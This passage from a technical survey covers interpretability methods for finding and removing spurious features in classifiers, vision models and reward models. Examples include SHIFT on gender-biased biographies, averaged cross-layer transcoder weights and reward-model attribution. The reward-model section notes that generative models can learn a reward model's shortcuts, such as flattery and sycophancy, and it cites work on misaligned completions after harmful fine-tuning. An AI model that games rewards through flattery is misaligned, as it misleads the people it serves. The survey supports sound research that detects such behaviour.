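2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. The researchers looked at the texts in which a feature was most active and at the words it made more or less likely. They rejected 55 of the 67, including a feature that responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept one that responded to "RN" and "nurse".
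3. Set the rejected features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the same biased data.

The table gives accuracy on the test data. The gender column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship. The last column gives the lowest accuracy of any group.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
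| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 neurons, chosen with the test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, although it had never seen a male nurse or a female professor. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers chose them using information that SHIFT doesn't need. The team later repeated the experiment on the Gemma-2-2B model, with over 2 billion parameters. Removing 43 features raised accuracy for the worst group from 18.2% to 50.0%, and retraining raised it to 92.9%. Removing the same number of random features had essentially no effect.

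These experiments confirm by intervention that the classifiers relied on the removed features. They are weaker evidence that SHIFT would expose a shortcut nobody suspected, because the researchers had built the gender cue into the data and so knew what an irrelevant feature might look like.

The cue was also easy to find without looking inside the model. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that ten features of the word embeddings account for most of SHIFT's effect. Removing only those gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. A simpler method in the post deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trains a new classifier on Pythia's first layer. It scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A ranking of words would probably have put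 "she" and "he" near the top, so this task doesn't show that internal features reveal more than words do. The post suggests harder tests, such as separating sycophancy from correctness.

The choice of data also helped. In the training data, a feature for female words made the correct answer more likely whenever it was active, so its effects added up. On balanced data, it would help with female nurses and hurt with female professors, so its average effect on the loss could be close to zero. A developer who pools effects on the loss should therefore use data in which the suspected shortcut works.

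### Cheaper selection and larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace attribution with regression. They run the model once on each text, record the strengths $z$ of its features, and find weights $A$ that predict the output $y$:

$$\min_A\;\mathcal{L}(y,A^{\top}z)+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

The second term sets most weights to zero, leaving only a short list of features. The method needs no backward passes. In tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters, it matched the accuracy of intervention-based methods on a benchmark of known circuits and took much less computing time. But the regression uses only correlations between activations. If a feature for "she" and a feature for nursing are always active together, it may select either, regardless of which one the model uses. Yin and colleagues describe the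 result as a map of dependencies rather than a measurement of causal effects.

Correlation can still sometimes select useful features. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared features chosen by attribution with features chosen by correlation in Gemma-2-9B by switching each set off. Switching off the attribution features worked better for reducing stereotypes that link race and gender to professions, and it didn't impair the model's ability to recognise which group a name suggests. For bias about education, switching off the correlation features worked better. A developer may therefore need to try both methods and compare the effects of switching off the features each one selects.

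In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI selected features by attribution instead of by change in activity. Their team had previously compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activity had changed most. But a feature can become more active without influencing the harmful answers, and attribution is meant to filter out such features.

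### Connection weights averaged over a corpus

The connections between features can also be pooled. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model with 18 layers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that imitates part of the model's computation. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. The weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ measures how well what $i$ writes matches what $j$ reads:

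$$V_{ij}=\Bigl\langle\sum_{\ell}d_i^{\ell},\,e_j\Bigr\rangle$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ is the vector that $i$ writes to layer $\ell$, $e_j$ is the vector that $j$ uses to read, and the sum covers the layers between them. The weight is the same for every text, so it seems to give a summary of the whole model without a corpus.

The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors inevitably overlap, and almost every pair gets some weight. Two features that are never active in the same text can have a large weight that never affects an answer. The researchers reduced this problem by multiplying each weight by a corpus statistic:

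$$V_{ij}^{\text{avg}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The fraction is the average strength of $i$, weighted by the strength of $j$. If $V_{ij}$ is 2 but the features are never active together, the result is zero. If $V_{ij}$ is 0.5 and the weighted average strength of $i$ is 3, the result is 1.5. For a feature that made the model name a game, the strongest connections were much easier to interpret after this correction.

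The correction has its own bias, because it can give a tiny weight a high rank when the two features are often active together. It also misses cases where one feature suppresses another. If a feature for high ratings always switched off a feature for complaints, the two would never be active together, and the averaged weight would be zero despite the strong influence. The formula also omits influence that passes through the model's attention layers. The researchers tested their explanations of single prompts by changing features and measuring the results, but they judged the averaged weights mostly by whether the connections made sense.

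### Evidence from vision models

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses similar statistics to search for shortcuts automatically, but in image classifiers. For each class, the method takes the feature that most affects the class's output and looks for other features with a high weight to it. If such a feature is rarely active together with the class feature in images of that class, the method flags it as spurious. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which both match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found.

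However, Anthropic's researchers attribute high weights with little joint activity to interference. In their own test, Chen and colleagues disabled the ten features with the highest weights for each of 50 classes in CLIP, another vision model. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22 when they ranked features by weights corrected for joint activity, but only to 0.48 when they used the raw weights. Many features with high raw weights therefore have little effect on accuracy. Switching off the graffiti feature in pictures with graffiti would show whether the classifier relies on it.

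The rule would also miss common shortcuts. In the biased biographies, every nurse's biography contained female words, so a text version of the rule would classify gender as a genuine feature.

Chen and colleagues used interventions to remove a known shortcut, the background in photographs of birds. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. But they found the background features by comparing images already sorted into land and water, so this result doesn't test the automatic search.

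### Reward models

Developers use reward models to train generative models. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and it learns to do this from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A generative model trained to earn high scores can pick up the reward model's shortcuts, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

Attribution is simpler here than for generated text, because the whole answer gets one score. That score usually comes from a linear layer with weights $w$ applied to a final vector of activations. If a sparse autoencoder splits this vector into features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $d_i$, the difference between the scores of a preferred answer and a rejected one is approximately

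$$r^{+}-r^{-}\approx\sum_i(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-})\,w^{\top}d_i$$

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, computes $w^{\top}d_i$ for every feature without running the model again. Multiplying each value by the feature's average difference in strength between preferred and rejected answers would rank the features over a whole dataset. For example, if a feature for flattery has $w^{\top}d_i=0.5$ and is stronger by 0.2 in preferred answers on average, it contributes 0.1 to the average difference in reward. The approximation leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

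Some studies rank features by their association with preferences instead. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features by whether their activity correlates with human preferences, and has GPT-4o describe them. One of its positive features responds to calculations and programming, another to privacy and ethics. The correlation shows what people preferred in the dataset, which may differ from what raises the model's score. *SAFER* (2025) also starts from preferred and rejected answers, and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. It then tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean the training data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the test changes the data and not the features themselves.

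*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces unstable preferences to a separable pattern of features that reward models rely on too much, and uses that pattern to detect the instability and correct it without retraining.

Differences in length can distort all such comparisons. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, using 16,384 features from Llama-3.1-8B. The high-reward texts are longer, so a feature that is more active in them may respond to good reasoning, to length, or to the solution being finished. Comparing texts of similar length that all reach an answer would help separate these explanations.

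*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by training particular features to represent length, sycophancy and confidence. Because the developer names these attributes in advance, the method can measure and reduce a reward model's reliance on them, but it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.
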